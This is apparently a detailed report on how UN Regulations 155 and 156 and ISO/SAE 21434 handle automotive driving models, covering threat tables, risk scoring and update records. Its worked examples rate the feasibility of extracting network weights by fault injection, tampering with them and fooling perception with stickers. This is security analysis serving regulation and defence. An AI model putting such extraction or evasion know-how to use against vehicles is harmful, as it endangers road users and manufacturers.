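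The annex's most useful idea for countering evasion appears next to rows 20.3 to 20.5, which deal with blocked monitoring, falsified mileage and altered diagnostic data. It suggests that manufacturers could counter manipulation of sensors by "correlating the data from different sources of information". If a sticker makes the camera network read a stop sign as a speed limit, lidar may still measure an octagonal plate, and a stored map may show a stop at that junction. Software can compare the three and slow the car. This works less well when the map is out of date or when one network has already merged the sensor data. A manufacturer can also satisfy rows 16.3 and 32.1 without this check, because the annex says only that manufacturers "could" use it and places the suggestion beside rows about falsified records.

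### Must an authority refuse a car whose maker ignored the model?

The argument that the regulation protects the weights starts with its definitions. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union defines risk as the potential that a threat will exploit vulnerabilities of a vehicle and cause harm "to the organization or to an individual". A theft that injures nobody but loses the company its lead over competitors is therefore a risk under Regulation 155. Part A lists extraction of vehicle data or code as a threat, and paragraph 5.1.3 requires an authority to refuse approval if the manufacturer's assessment left out any of the listed threats. So a manufacturer that never considered theft of its driving model has not completed the assessment, and the authority must refuse approval.

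Each step is reasonably sound except the last. Suppose a carmaker's assessment discusses row 19.1 only for its navigation software. The carmaker can say that it considered the listed threat. The authority can reply that the assessment must be exhaustive and cover the vehicle's individual elements, including the driving computer, which is one of the most important. The authority has the better argument, but it must first notice the omission, and no row prompts it to look for a model.

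If the carmaker does list the driving model under 19.1, rates its theft as a moderate financial loss, points to its existing access control and accepts the remaining risk, the duty to refuse is of little use. The carmaker considered the threat and applied the listed mitigation, and the regulation requires only "proportionate" measures. The authority would have to show that the rating was wrong. It also might never test the protection, because it tests by sampling and focuses on risks the assessment rated as high, though it can test others.

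The definitions also have gaps that a reluctant manufacturer could use. The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an "asset" or a mitigation, but it does not define "asset" or incorporate the test for one in ISO/SAE 21434. It defines cyber security as a condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from threats to electrical or electronic components. A car works the same after someone copies its model, so a manufacturer could argue that the regulation does not cover copying. The annex defeats most of that argument, because its row on product piracy would be pointless if the regulation covered only threats to how a car works.

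Theft from a training server is harder to fit within the definition of risk, because the definition refers to vulnerabilities "of a vehicle" and the thief exploits a weakness of a data centre. The rows on back-end servers show that the drafters meant to cover more than the car itself, but those rows concern servers connected with vehicles in the field.

The definition also refers to "the organization" without identifying it. If an outside company trained the model and still owns it, a theft harms that company first and may not harm the carmaker at all. A British concept from April 2026 would settle part of this by allowing the approval of components and separate technical units under Regulation 155, with a management system and risk assessment for each manufacturer, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. A firm that sells complete driving computers could then have to assess harm to itself.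 The concept covers electrical and electronic assemblies, so it probably wouldn't cover a firm that sells only the weights.

### The claim that the regulation ignores AI

Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, write that regulations such as Regulation 155 "do not consider AI-related aspects" and apply only to traditional, algorithm-based systems. They work for the BSI, the parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, and they propose 50 requirements of their own.

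The second half of this claim misstates the regulation's legal scope. Regulation 155 applies to any vehicle in the listed categories that has at least one electronic control unit, with no exception for units that run neural networks. That half may still be a fair description of how auditors worked when the paper appeared in 2023.

How well Regulation 155 protects a driving model depends on the attack. Alagarswamy and colleagues name three security problems specific to AI, which are copying a model's functionality, evasion and data poisoning. Annex 5 has no row for copying functionality, lists unsuitable mitigations for evasion and covers data poisoning only loosely. Their list leaves out reading the weights from a chip and overwriting them, which are long-standing attacks on other kinds of files. Annex 5 covers these because its drafters wrote about files and software in general. The regulation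 therefore protects the model as a file in the car, with the weaknesses already described, but largely overlooks attacks that imitate the model, fool it or corrupt the data it learns from.

Several other sources agree, though they are not all independent. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) places Regulation 155 among automotive rules "largely" without AI-specific features and notes its focus on organisational processes. Von Twickel also co-wrote the paper with the 50 requirements, and BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), which describes standards for AI-specific risks as still missing, comes from the same project. A separate survey, *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), finds that ISO/SAE 21434 gives useful guidance on identifying threats but does not address the security problems of AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing still found no EU rules specific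 to AI-based vehicle technology in February 2026.

### The official guidance and the French review

An interpretation document accompanies the regulation and explains to authorities and manufacturers how to apply it. WP.29 endorsed it in November 2020, before the regulation entered into force, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155* (2021). GRVA thought that the regulation stands on its own but that members new to cyber security would benefit from guidance, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The Vehicle Certification Agency refers manufacturers to the document on supplier risks and suggests reflecting those risks in contracts. For a driving model bought from a supplier, the contract may be the only document that specifies how the supplier must protect the weights.

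None of the published summaries of changes to the document mentions neural networks or other machine-learning models. The record includes the clarification on older vehicle types, the results of the authorities' workshops and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2022 proposal by SAE International, an engineering association, for new references to ISO/SAE 21434. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a 2024 amendment aligned the guidance with the regulation's extension to motorcycles and similar vehicles. The 2026 proposals concern vehicles modified after the original approval.

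The document could still greatly affect driving models, because the regulation requires it to reflect any common interpretation that GRVA reaches when authorities disagree. If one authority objected that another's criteria for row 19.1 don't cover model weights, the resulting interpretation could bind all authorities without an amendment to Annex 5.

Governments have also examined whether the regulation suits automated vehicles. France submitted a "high-level review" of this question on 14 November 2022, listed on GlobalAutoRegs. The review was part of a wider screening of UN vehicle rules, which France presented to WP.29 in June 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Report on the fitness of UN Regulations and UN Global Technical Regulations*, 2023). GlobalAutoRegs' companion *Report on the fitness of WP.29 Regulations and Global Technical Regulations* (2023) describes the findings as the experts' current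 opinions, which might change considerably.

The review did not lead to any wording on driving models. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the screening had moved on to three general topics, none of them cyber security: vehicle categories and the scope of regulations, the driver's tasks other than driving itself, and communication with users. The version of Regulation 155 that entered into force in January 2025 still contains nothing about neural networks.

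### How a row for driving models could come about

Britain's proposal on the operators of automated fleets shows how Annex 5 can be extended to a risk its drafters did not foresee. A forthcoming UN regulation on automated driving would let an operator switch off the automated driving system remotely, which makes a break-in at the operator more serious. Britain would amend the table of threats in Part A, with entries including spoofed messages, injected code and unauthorised access, and add corresponding mitigations to Part B, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer would identify the risks operators pose and tell operators the minimum security it expects of workstations connected to the driving system.

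A government could use the same method for driving models. Under heading 19, a new example might read "extraction of a trained model or its parameters", with encrypted storage as the mitigation. Another might cover objects or images that mislead a vehicle's perception, with comparison of independent sensors required rather than suggested. Others in the industry already use this vocabulary. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) lists the model package and the mechanism for storing and loading it among the components that a certifier can evaluate.

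These few lines of text would have a considerable legal effect. An authority would have to refuse approval if a manufacturer's assessment left out the model, so the manufacturer could no longer discuss row 19.1 only for its navigation software. It would also have to adopt the new mitigation wherever it was relevant to the risk. The text would now mention encryption explicitly, although the manufacturer could still argue that weak encryption was proportionate.

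WP.29 does adopt changes of this kind. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International asked in May 2022 for clarification on authenticating satellite-navigation messages, and WP.29 adopted improved examples of spoofing in June 2023. Row 4.1 now lists satellite-navigation messages as an example. A row on driving models would be more contentious because it would require some manufacturers to change their hardware.

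So far, the people working on AI security have taken their proposals somewhere other than the task force that maintains Regulation 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* shows that BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) went to GRVA in January 2025 under an agenda item on artificial intelligence in vehicles. Britain did take its proposal on operators to the task force, which considered proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems in April 2026, according to the minutes summarised on GlobalAutoRegs.

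## How does ISO/SAE 21434 rate the risk to a driving model?

ISO/SAE 21434 rates a risk from 1 to 5 by combining how much harm an attack would do with how easily someone could carry it out. An altered driving model can reach 5 because it can cause a crash. A stolen copy may get no rating, because the standard requires manufacturers to rate harm to road users but makes rating harm to themselves optional.

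Because most manufacturers use the standard to meet Regulation 155, the choices it leaves open affect how well a car protects its driving model.

### The steps of the analysis

ISO/SAE 21434 rates risk using a method called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE, 2021), defines most of the terms. The table shows how they apply to an invented perception network in a motorway assistant.

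| Term | Meaning in the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One or more components that perform a function at the level of the vehicle | The motorway assistant, with its cameras, driving computer and software |
| Asset | An object that has value or contributes to value | The network's weights |
| Cybersecurity property | An attribute that can be worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability | The integrity of the weights |
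| Damage scenario | A harmful consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user | The car does not brake for a stationary vehicle, and the crash injures people |
| Threat scenario | A potential cause of the compromise that leads to the damage | Someone alters the weights so that the network overlooks stationary vehicles |
| Attack path | The deliberate actions that bring the threat about | Open the computer, defeat its start-up check and write new weights to storage |
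| Impact | An estimate of how bad the damage is | Severe |
| Attack feasibility | How easily someone could complete the attack path | High |
| Risk value | A number from 1 to 5, from impact and feasibility | 5 |
| Treatment | What the manufacturer does about the risk | Strengthen the start-up check |

According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), the manufacturer can treat a risk by avoiding, reducing, sharing or retaining it. It could avoid a risk by leaving a function out of the car, or share it with a supplier by contract. If it retains a risk because of an assumption, it records the reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim". For a driving model, the claim might be that nobody can read the storage of a particular chip. The manufacturer then has to watch for research that proves the claim wrong.

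*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard's own worked example, an attack on a headlamp. An attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and sends false commands through the car's gateway to the lamp. The light goes out at night and the car hits a tree. The example rates the impact as severe and the feasibility as medium, which gives a risk value of 4. The paper's own method, which uses a public catalogue of attack patterns, gives the same attack a 3. Two competent analysts can therefore rate the same attack on a headlamp differently, and the risk to a neural network is harder to rate.

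The analysis covers one item at a time, in series-production cars. The standard's scope excludes prototypes, although a test car may well carry next year's driving model. It also excludes back-end servers. An engineer may consider them, but the standard does not require anyone to rate the risk of weights being stolen from a training server.

### Whose damage counts?

The standard defines an asset as an "object that has value, or contributes to value". It does not specify who must value the object, so the weights of a driving model easily qualify.

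The definition of a damage scenario is much narrower. ISO/SAE define it as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user". A road user is a person who uses a road, such as a passenger, pedestrian, cyclist, motorist or vehicle owner. A carmaker is not a road user, so losing its lead over a competitor is not in itself a damage scenario.

ISO/SAE 21434 defines a threat scenario as a potential cause of a damage scenario, and an attack path as a way to bring about a threat scenario. If the theft of a driving model affects no road user, then strictly speaking it has no damage scenario, so there is no threat scenario to analyse, no attack path to rate and no risk value to calculate.

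The manufacturer rates each damage scenario in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023), all four concern consequences for road users, so the financial category does not cover the manufacturer's lost sales. A manufacturer may add further categories if it can justify them, and Breier and Hou note that these can cover an organisation's own assets. Bühl's *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* also interprets the standard as allowing, but not requiring, ratings of losses to manufacturers, suppliers or fleet operators.

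The standard's wording was broader in draft. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020), an account of that draft, describes a damage scenario as an adverse consequence or undesirable result of compromising an asset. It does not mention road users, and it has impact rated for "stakeholders". A manufacturer's loss would have fitted that wording without an extra category.

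One example in the published standard still fits the broader reading. According to Bühl, Annex H treats both the confidentiality and the integrity of firmware as worth protecting in a body control unit, the computer that operates functions such as the lights. He interprets the harm from lost confidentiality as leaked know-how, which hurts the manufacturer and is unrelated to safety. The annex only illustrates the method, so it does not require anyone to rate such a loss, but it makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a TARA should exclude stolen software.

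Bühl suggests testing whether something is an asset by completing a sentence that names the security property, the consequence and who suffers it. For an altered driving model, the sentence might be "If someone violates the integrity of the weights, the car may hit a pedestrian." That harm falls within the standard. For a stolen model, it might be "If someone violates the confidentiality of the weights, the manufacturer loses sales." The standard does not require the manufacturer to count that harm, because the manufacturer itself suffers it.

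Regulation 155 covers a wider range of harm, because its definition of risk includes harm to "the organization" and Annex 5 lists the theft of software in row 19.1. A manufacturer that rates only harm to road users can complete the standard's analysis and still fall short of the assessment the regulation requires. It can avoid this by adding a category for its own losses or by assessing row 19.1 separately.

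Bühl advises companies to rate the impact on stakeholders other than road users from the start, and to use one fixed list of them across the whole organisation. Otherwise one analyst rates only road users while another includes a fleet operator's downtime, and nobody notices that the results are not comparable. He works for itemis, which sells software with this feature, but the advice is sound whatever tool a company uses. Without a shared list, a technical service comparing two driving computers would find the theft of model weights in only one of the analyses, even though no difference between the computers explained it.

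The motive for such theft was known long before the standard appeared. EVITA, an earlier European project on vehicle security, listed possible attackers by their aims. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that one was a competing manufacturer that wants to learn a product's technical specifications.

### Points for the attacker's effort

ISO/SAE 21434 rates impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating draws on ISO 26262, the industry's standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions, so security engineers need to agree on that rating with safety engineers.

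Attack feasibility also has four levels, from very low to high. The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating it, but Annex G gives three examples. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five kinds of effort. Breier and Hou list the annex's example values.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
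| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the vulnerability and to develop and carry out the attack. The window of opportunity depends on how much access the attacker has to the target and for how long. A lower total means an easier attack. A total of 0 to 13 points gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

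Time has an outsized effect on the total. An attack that takes up to six months gets 17 points, 13 more than one that takes up to one month, and that difference is enough on its own to move a rating from high to very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) also gives 17 points for up to six months. The EVITA scale, as listed by Abouelnaga and Jakobs, gives only 10, so readers comparing published analyses have to check which scale each one uses.

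An attack often takes several steps, and several paths may lead to the same goal. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that calculates the ratings automatically. It gives each path the scores of its hardest step and uses the easiest path to rate the threat. This makes sense because an attacker has to complete every step but can choose the path.

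The manufacturer then looks up the risk value in a matrix. The one below is the example in Annex H of the standard, as Marques and colleagues reproduce it. Manufacturers may use a different matrix.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a manufacturer rates the impact of model theft as negligible, the bottom row gives a risk value of 1, even if anyone with a cable could copy the weights.

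Annex G's other two methods make no allowance for how well the hardware resists an attack. One looks only at where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network is highly feasible, and an attack that requires physical access has very low feasibility. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws, and multiplies four weights:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

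Here *V* stands for the attacker's position, *C* for the complexity of the attack, *P* for the access rights it requires and *U* for whether it needs a user's cooperation. A physical attack has *V* = 0.20. Even when the other three values are the most favourable to the attacker, *E* is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91. The method rates everything up to 1.05 as very low, so every physical attack gets that rating.

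Breier and Hou object that both methods assign the same rating to an open debug port that exposes a secret shared by a whole fleet and to a secret inside a tested security chip. The objection applies to driving models because both methods rate the theft of weights from a scrapped computer as very low feasibility, however well or poorly the computer is protected. The risk value therefore cannot exceed 1 for a major impact or 2 for a severe one.

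### A perception network with numbers

Suppose every car of one type carries the same perception network. The driving computer blocks its debug port, protects its storage against reading and checks the network's signature at start-up. Researchers buy one of these computers from a scrapyard and try to copy the network's weights.

The attackers need up to six months to find a way past the protection by disturbing the chip's power supply just as the chip checks whether reading is allowed (17 points). They are experts (6) and need confidential details of the chip and its software (7). They own the computer, so their opportunity is unlimited (0), and their equipment is specialised (4). The total is 34, so the attack's feasibility is rated very low.

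The researchers then publish their method. Someone who follows it needs up to a week (1), some proficiency (3), no secret knowledge (0) and the same equipment (4), and can buy another scrapped computer (0). The total is now 8, and the feasibility is high, although the cars have not changed.

For tampering, suppose the attacker has altered the network to overlook stationary vehicles and has to get it past the start-up check. The first attempt again scores 34. Breier and Hou assume that someone who repeats a published electromagnetic-pulse attack of this kind still needs an expert's skill, because the right position and timing differ from one target to the next. The window of opportunity also matters more than it does for theft, because altering a particular car requires access to that car, while a thief can use any computer of the same type.

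| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, first time | 17 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 34 | Very low | Major, if rated | 1 |
| Extraction, repeated | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | High | Major, if rated | 4 |
| Tampering, first time, own car | 17 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 34 | Very low | Severe | 2 |
| Tampering, repeated, own car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High | Severe | 5 |
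| Tampering, repeated, in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium | Severe | 4 |
| Tampering, repeated, a stranger's car | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low | Severe | 3 |

An owner who installs an altered network probably wants the car to ignore speed limits or stop giving repeated warnings, not to overlook stationary vehicles, but the network may have side effects that nobody tested. Breier and Hou note that an owner's attack on their own car counts under the standard when it endangers others.

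The points, thresholds and matrix come from examples in the standard, and the levels for the repeated attacks match reference values that Breier and Hou derived from published attacks. The rest are assumptions for this example: the six months, the confidential knowledge, the impact ratings and the extra category for the manufacturer's own loss. Without that category, the two extraction rows would have no impact rating and therefore no risk value.

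Some of these assumptions affect the rating more than others. If everything the researchers needed to know was public, the first extraction would score 27 and still have very low feasibility. If they also needed only a month, it would score 14, which is medium feasibility, and the risk value would rise from 1 to 3. A month is quite realistic. In one attack that Breier and Hou cite, researchers read out the complete firmware of an instrument cluster in about three days, with about 300,000 attempts to disturb its power supply. If the manufacturer left the debug port open, even the first extraction would have high feasibility.

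Breier and Hou conclude that a rating of very low amounts to a claim that the hardware resists attack, even if nobody has tested it. They propose rating attacks as if the method were already known, treating technical details as public, and not counting a protection until there is evidence that it works. The evidence they require depends on the impact and on whether a successful attack reaches beyond one unit. They require test results for an attack that has major impact and yields a secret shared by many cars, but no evidence for one with negligible impact.

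Breier and Hou's proposal suits driving models because attackers have many years to repeat a published method. The commercial reason to protect a model weakens as it ages, but an altered network in an old car can still injure someone. In either case, the proposal helps only if someone rates the impact. A manufacturer that leaves its own loss out of the impact rating could adopt the method in full and still have no reason to test how well the computer keeps the weights secret.

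The manufacturer's choice to rate the first attacker or a later one also determines whether it reduces the risk. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. For the first attacker, extraction scores 1 and tampering scores 2, so a manufacturer using that threshold would do nothing about either. If it assumes the method is public, extraction scores 4 and tampering up to 5.

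### Theft as a step towards a crash

Model theft can also harm road users, because a thief can use the weights to prepare evasion attacks. If such an attack uses a sticker to make cars misread a stop sign, the damage scenario is a collision at the junction, and the theft is one step in the attack path that leads to it. The manufacturer therefore has to consider the confidentiality of the weights under the standard's safety category. Breier and Hou apply the same reasoning to cryptographic keys, whose disclosure affects safety only if it gives an attacker access to a safety-relevant function.

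How much stealing the weights adds to the risk depends on how hard the sticker attack would be without them. The method accounts for this in the points it assigns for the knowledge an attack requires. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which rates attacks on a car's camera system, gives the maximum of 11 points to an attack that needs full knowledge of the system's internals. An attacker who has the weights already has that knowledge.

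Suppose an expert with the weights needs up to a month and ordinary equipment to make a working sticker, and can easily reach a road sign. Without the weights, the expert needs up to six months to train a similar network and experiment. The impact is severe in every case.

| How the attacker prepares the sticker | Points, in the order of the table of factors | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
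| With a similar network, without theft | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| After a first extraction | 17 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 4 | 35 | Very low | 2 |
| After a repeated extraction | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| With weights that someone has put online | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 11 | High | 5 |

Until someone publishes a way to extract the weights, theft doesn't raise the risk, because training a similar network is easier. Both approaches get the same points for time, expertise and opportunity, but training requires no confidential knowledge and only ordinary equipment. Once an extraction method is published, theft becomes easier than training and raises the risk from 3 to 4. If the weights are online, the risk rises to 5.

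These figures are uncertain. For the repeated extraction, the calculation counts only the slower of the two steps. If the sticker took a full month and the extraction another week, the total time would exceed a month, the points for time would rise from 4 to 17 and the feasibility would fall to very low. Breier and Hou also caution that their reference values do not cover attacks on sensors. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) developed a way to measure the risk to machine-learning models in autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value can represent an attacker's effort, and instead use four values and interpret each separately.

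Stealing a driving model's weights cannot make the model harder to deceive, but how much the weights would help an attacker is less certain. A manufacturer that leaves theft out of its safety analysis should therefore be able to show that the weights would not help much. It may be able to do so if attackers can already use similar networks to design stickers that deceive the model.

Even so, a safety rating does not guarantee that the manufacturer will protect the weights. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk of a collision, and it can do that by making the network harder to fool or by checking the camera images against a map. Those measures may protect road users better than encryption, but they leave the weights as easy to copy as before.

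### Published analyses of driving networks

The most direct attempt to apply TARA to a driving network comes from the FZI Research Center for Information Technology and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines TARA's analysis of attacks with the hazard analysis from ISO 26262, which covers what happens when a system fails by itself. The paper uses both because the same weakness in a network can cause an accident or help an attacker.

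The analysis covers a camera-based perception network in a car that can drive itself under certain conditions. The network detects objects, reads traffic signs and passes its results to a separate planning system. The analysis starts from five known limitations of neural networks: they perform poorly in situations missing from their training data, need a lot of computing power, are hard to explain, sometimes produce physically implausible results, and are highly sensitive to small changes in the input.

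For each limitation, Pavlitska and colleagues described a hazard and one or more threats. For safety, they rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent an accident. For security, they rated impact and feasibility and chose how to treat the risk. In one scenario, an attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle and the network wrongly identifies the road as empty. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the impact as high because the attack could cause a crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They rated the resulting risk as high and chose to reduce it, partly by training the network on such attacks.

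Five of the nine threats were rated high risk. All five arise from unfamiliar situations or from sensitivity to small changes, and they include poisoned training data. In this analysis, a limitation can matter more for security than for safety. For example, implausible results, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, had a relatively low safety impact, but an attacker could provoke them to mislead the car.

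The paper acknowledges that its ratings are a matter of judgement, and it uses high, medium and low instead of the standard's points and risk values. Some of the ratings are open to question. The paper rates poisoning as highly feasible on the grounds that injecting manipulated images is easy. That is plausible if a manufacturer trains on images from a public collection, but an attacker would find it much harder to slip images into data that the manufacturer records with its own cars and keeps on its own servers. Rating the attack on the five factors would have shown this difference.

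The study's most important feature for the protection of weights is its choice of assets. Pavlitska and colleagues identified six and analysed three: the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs. They set aside the environment in which the software runs, the configuration and calibration data, and the model update and training pipeline, because the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect them. The security properties they assigned were integrity, availability and the ability to trace decisions. No threat in the analysis involves copying the network. That omission is reasonable for a study of weaknesses inherent in neural networks, but a manufacturer that used it as a template would miss both the theft of weights and their replacement in storage.

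Earlier work has a similar focus. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues applied TARA to an autonomous vehicle's perception system in 2023 and included manipulated traffic signs among their scenarios. In 2024, Grosse and Alahi assessed how exposed various driving tasks are to attacks on AI and how severe the results would be, but did not carry out a complete TARA. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* also starts its analysis of the camera system from what an attacker can do to the images.

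Breier and Hou come closer to the problem of theft, listing proprietary algorithms and models "whose confidentiality has financial value" among the assets that hardware attacks threaten. They also note that such attacks can reveal a machine-learning model's parameters, for example through the power a chip consumes. Their worked example, however, is a gateway, the computer that routes messages between parts of the car. The example covers keys, a start-up check and a speed limiter, but no neural network.

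Another reason companies may leave out extraction is to keep the analysis manageable. Yang and colleagues' tool uses language models, and the supplier UAES and the carmaker Xiaomi have it in their security platforms, where it has produced more than 8,200 diagrams of possible attacks. In four vehicle projects, it found 11 attack paths that testers confirmed and the companies then fixed. Users can exclude certain attacks, and the examples include fault injection, opening up chips and measuring their power consumption or other emissions. Excluding these would remove several of the most likely ways of copying a driving model's weights from a scrapped computer.

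### When a supplier owns the model

A carmaker that buys its driving model usually cannot complete the analysis alone, because the work requires both its own knowledge of the car and the supplier's knowledge of the model. A third company may also have built the computer that runs the model. The standard provides for a cybersecurity interface agreement, in which customer and supplier decide who does which part of the security work.

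The template in *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), from the German industry association VDA, makes the carmaker responsible for the TARA and the security goals that follow from it. The supplier checks them against its own generic TARA, prepared without a particular car in mind. Both sides analyse vulnerabilities. For many documents, the template lets a company hand over a short version and show the full one on site, which suits a supplier that does not want details of its network on a customer's servers.

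The division of work is sensible for safety, because only the carmaker knows what the car does with the network's output. It is less suitable for theft, because the carmaker must rate harm to road users and may rate harm to itself, but the loss from a stolen model falls mainly on the supplier. If the supplier's generic TARA rates theft as major and the carmaker's does not rate it at all, the supplier will notice the difference when it checks the carmaker's analysis, but the carmaker is still responsible for the result. A supplier that wants its weights protected should therefore make this a contract requirement, whatever risk value the carmaker assigns.

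The supplier also needs information from its customer. Normally, security evidence passes from the chip maker to the control unit supplier and then to the carmaker. Breier and Hou suggest questions for this chain, such as which secrets the computer processes outside its security module, which debug ports stay open in production and whether each device has its own keys. A company that sells only a driving model has to ask the carmaker these questions, because its weights will be in a computer that someone else chose. The standard defines the interface agreement as one between customer and supplier about shared security work, so it can also include duties for the customer.

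The answer about keys can be misleading when a key only encrypts a driving model. Breier and Hou recommend giving each vehicle its own keys, so that a thief who extracts one cannot use it on other cars. This works well when the key is the secret worth stealing, but a thief who extracts a model's encryption key from one computer can decrypt the same weights that every other car carries.

### The current edition and its companion

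Breier and Hou's analysis of October 2026 still used the standard's first edition, from August 2021. They say a companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is under publication. It develops the standard's "cybersecurity assurance levels", which determine how rigorously a company has to work on a component. The 2021 edition's example gives physical attacks the lowest level available for each degree of impact, so it would not lead a company to examine very closely how well a driving computer resists extraction.

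PAS 8475 also introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the feasibility that should remain after the manufacturer has added its protections. A carmaker and the supplier of a driving model could use it to agree that extracting the model must have a feasibility of "low or below". They would still have to decide whether that rating applies to the first attacker or to everyone who reads the published method afterwards.

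## What does Regulation 156 require when a driving model is updated?

When a manufacturer updates a driving model, Regulation 156 requires it to record what changed, work out whether the change affects any type approval, and protect the update against manipulation. It does not require the manufacturer to keep the weights secret. The manufacturer initially decides whether it needs to notify the approval authority about the new model, and the authority may check a sample of these decisions.

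### Approval of the update process

Regulation 156 has the same two stages as Regulation 155. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its processes, in this case its software update management system (SUMS), and then approval of the vehicle type. An expired SUMS certificate has milder consequences than an expired CSMS certificate, because existing type approvals stay valid. The manufacturer still needs a current SUMS certificate to apply for new approvals.

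Both stages concern how the manufacturer updates its cars, not how well the software drives. Two cars belong to the same type under Regulation 156 if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential design of their update process, so new weights for the driving model do not create a new type. If the new weights affect an approval, it is usually one under another regulation, such as Regulation 152 on automatic emergency braking or Regulation 171 on driver-control assistance systems, which help to steer and brake while the driver remains responsible.

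### Do weights count as software?

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer can argue that weights are data and not software. This argument is much weaker under Regulation 156, which defines software as the part of an electronic control system that "consists of digital data and instruction". This definition describes a control system's software as a whole, and the weights are part of the data in it. A manufacturer could still argue that the word "and" excludes a weights file because the file contains no instructions. The regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters", so a package that contains only new weights qualifies.

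These definitions apply only to Regulation 156. But if a carmaker argues under Regulation 155 that stealing a model's weights is not stealing software, an authority could cite the definitions, because the two regulations entered into force together and the same task force maintains both.

### The software identification number

An RXSWIN, or "RX Software Identification Number", identifies the software relevant to one type approval. The manufacturer defines the identifier, and the X stands for the number of the UN regulation. The parts supplier ZF gives the example R48-001, where 48 is the number of the lighting regulation. A diagram by Zastrow shows a separate identifier for each regulation, so one car can have several.

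Suppose a perception network serves both the emergency brake and a motorway assistant. The manufacturer might give the braking software the identifier R152-003 and the assistant's software R171-005. The manufacturer must keep an auditable register of all the relevant software for each identifier, so the network appears in both registers. An inspector can read the identifiers through the car's diagnostic port, but needs the register to see which version of the network they refer to.

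The original version of the regulation does not require manufacturers to use RXSWINs. Manufacturers that use them may keep them outside the car, but must then declare the software versions to the authority and make those versions readable through the diagnostic port.

### A retrained network, from the training server to the car

Suppose this network recognises motorcyclists too late at dusk. The manufacturer retrains it on more recordings of such scenes and plans to send the new weights over the air. The network's structure, the code around it and the functions offered to the driver stay the same.

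The manufacturer has to give the new version a unique identification, including what the regulation calls integrity validation data. This is usually a hash, a short number computed from the entire file, which in practice changes if even one weight does. The manufacturer must also record the hardware, software versions and relevant parameters of each affected type-approved system before and after the update. The required records don't include the weights or the training data. Years later, an investigator could use these records to establish which network a car was supposed to have, but not why that network behaved differently from its predecessor.

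Next, the manufacturer needs to identify which other systems depend on the network. For example, the emergency brake might act only when the network detects an obstacle with a confidence score of at least 90%. If retraining raises the network's scores in general, the same threshold could cause the car to brake for shadows, even though nobody changed the braking software.

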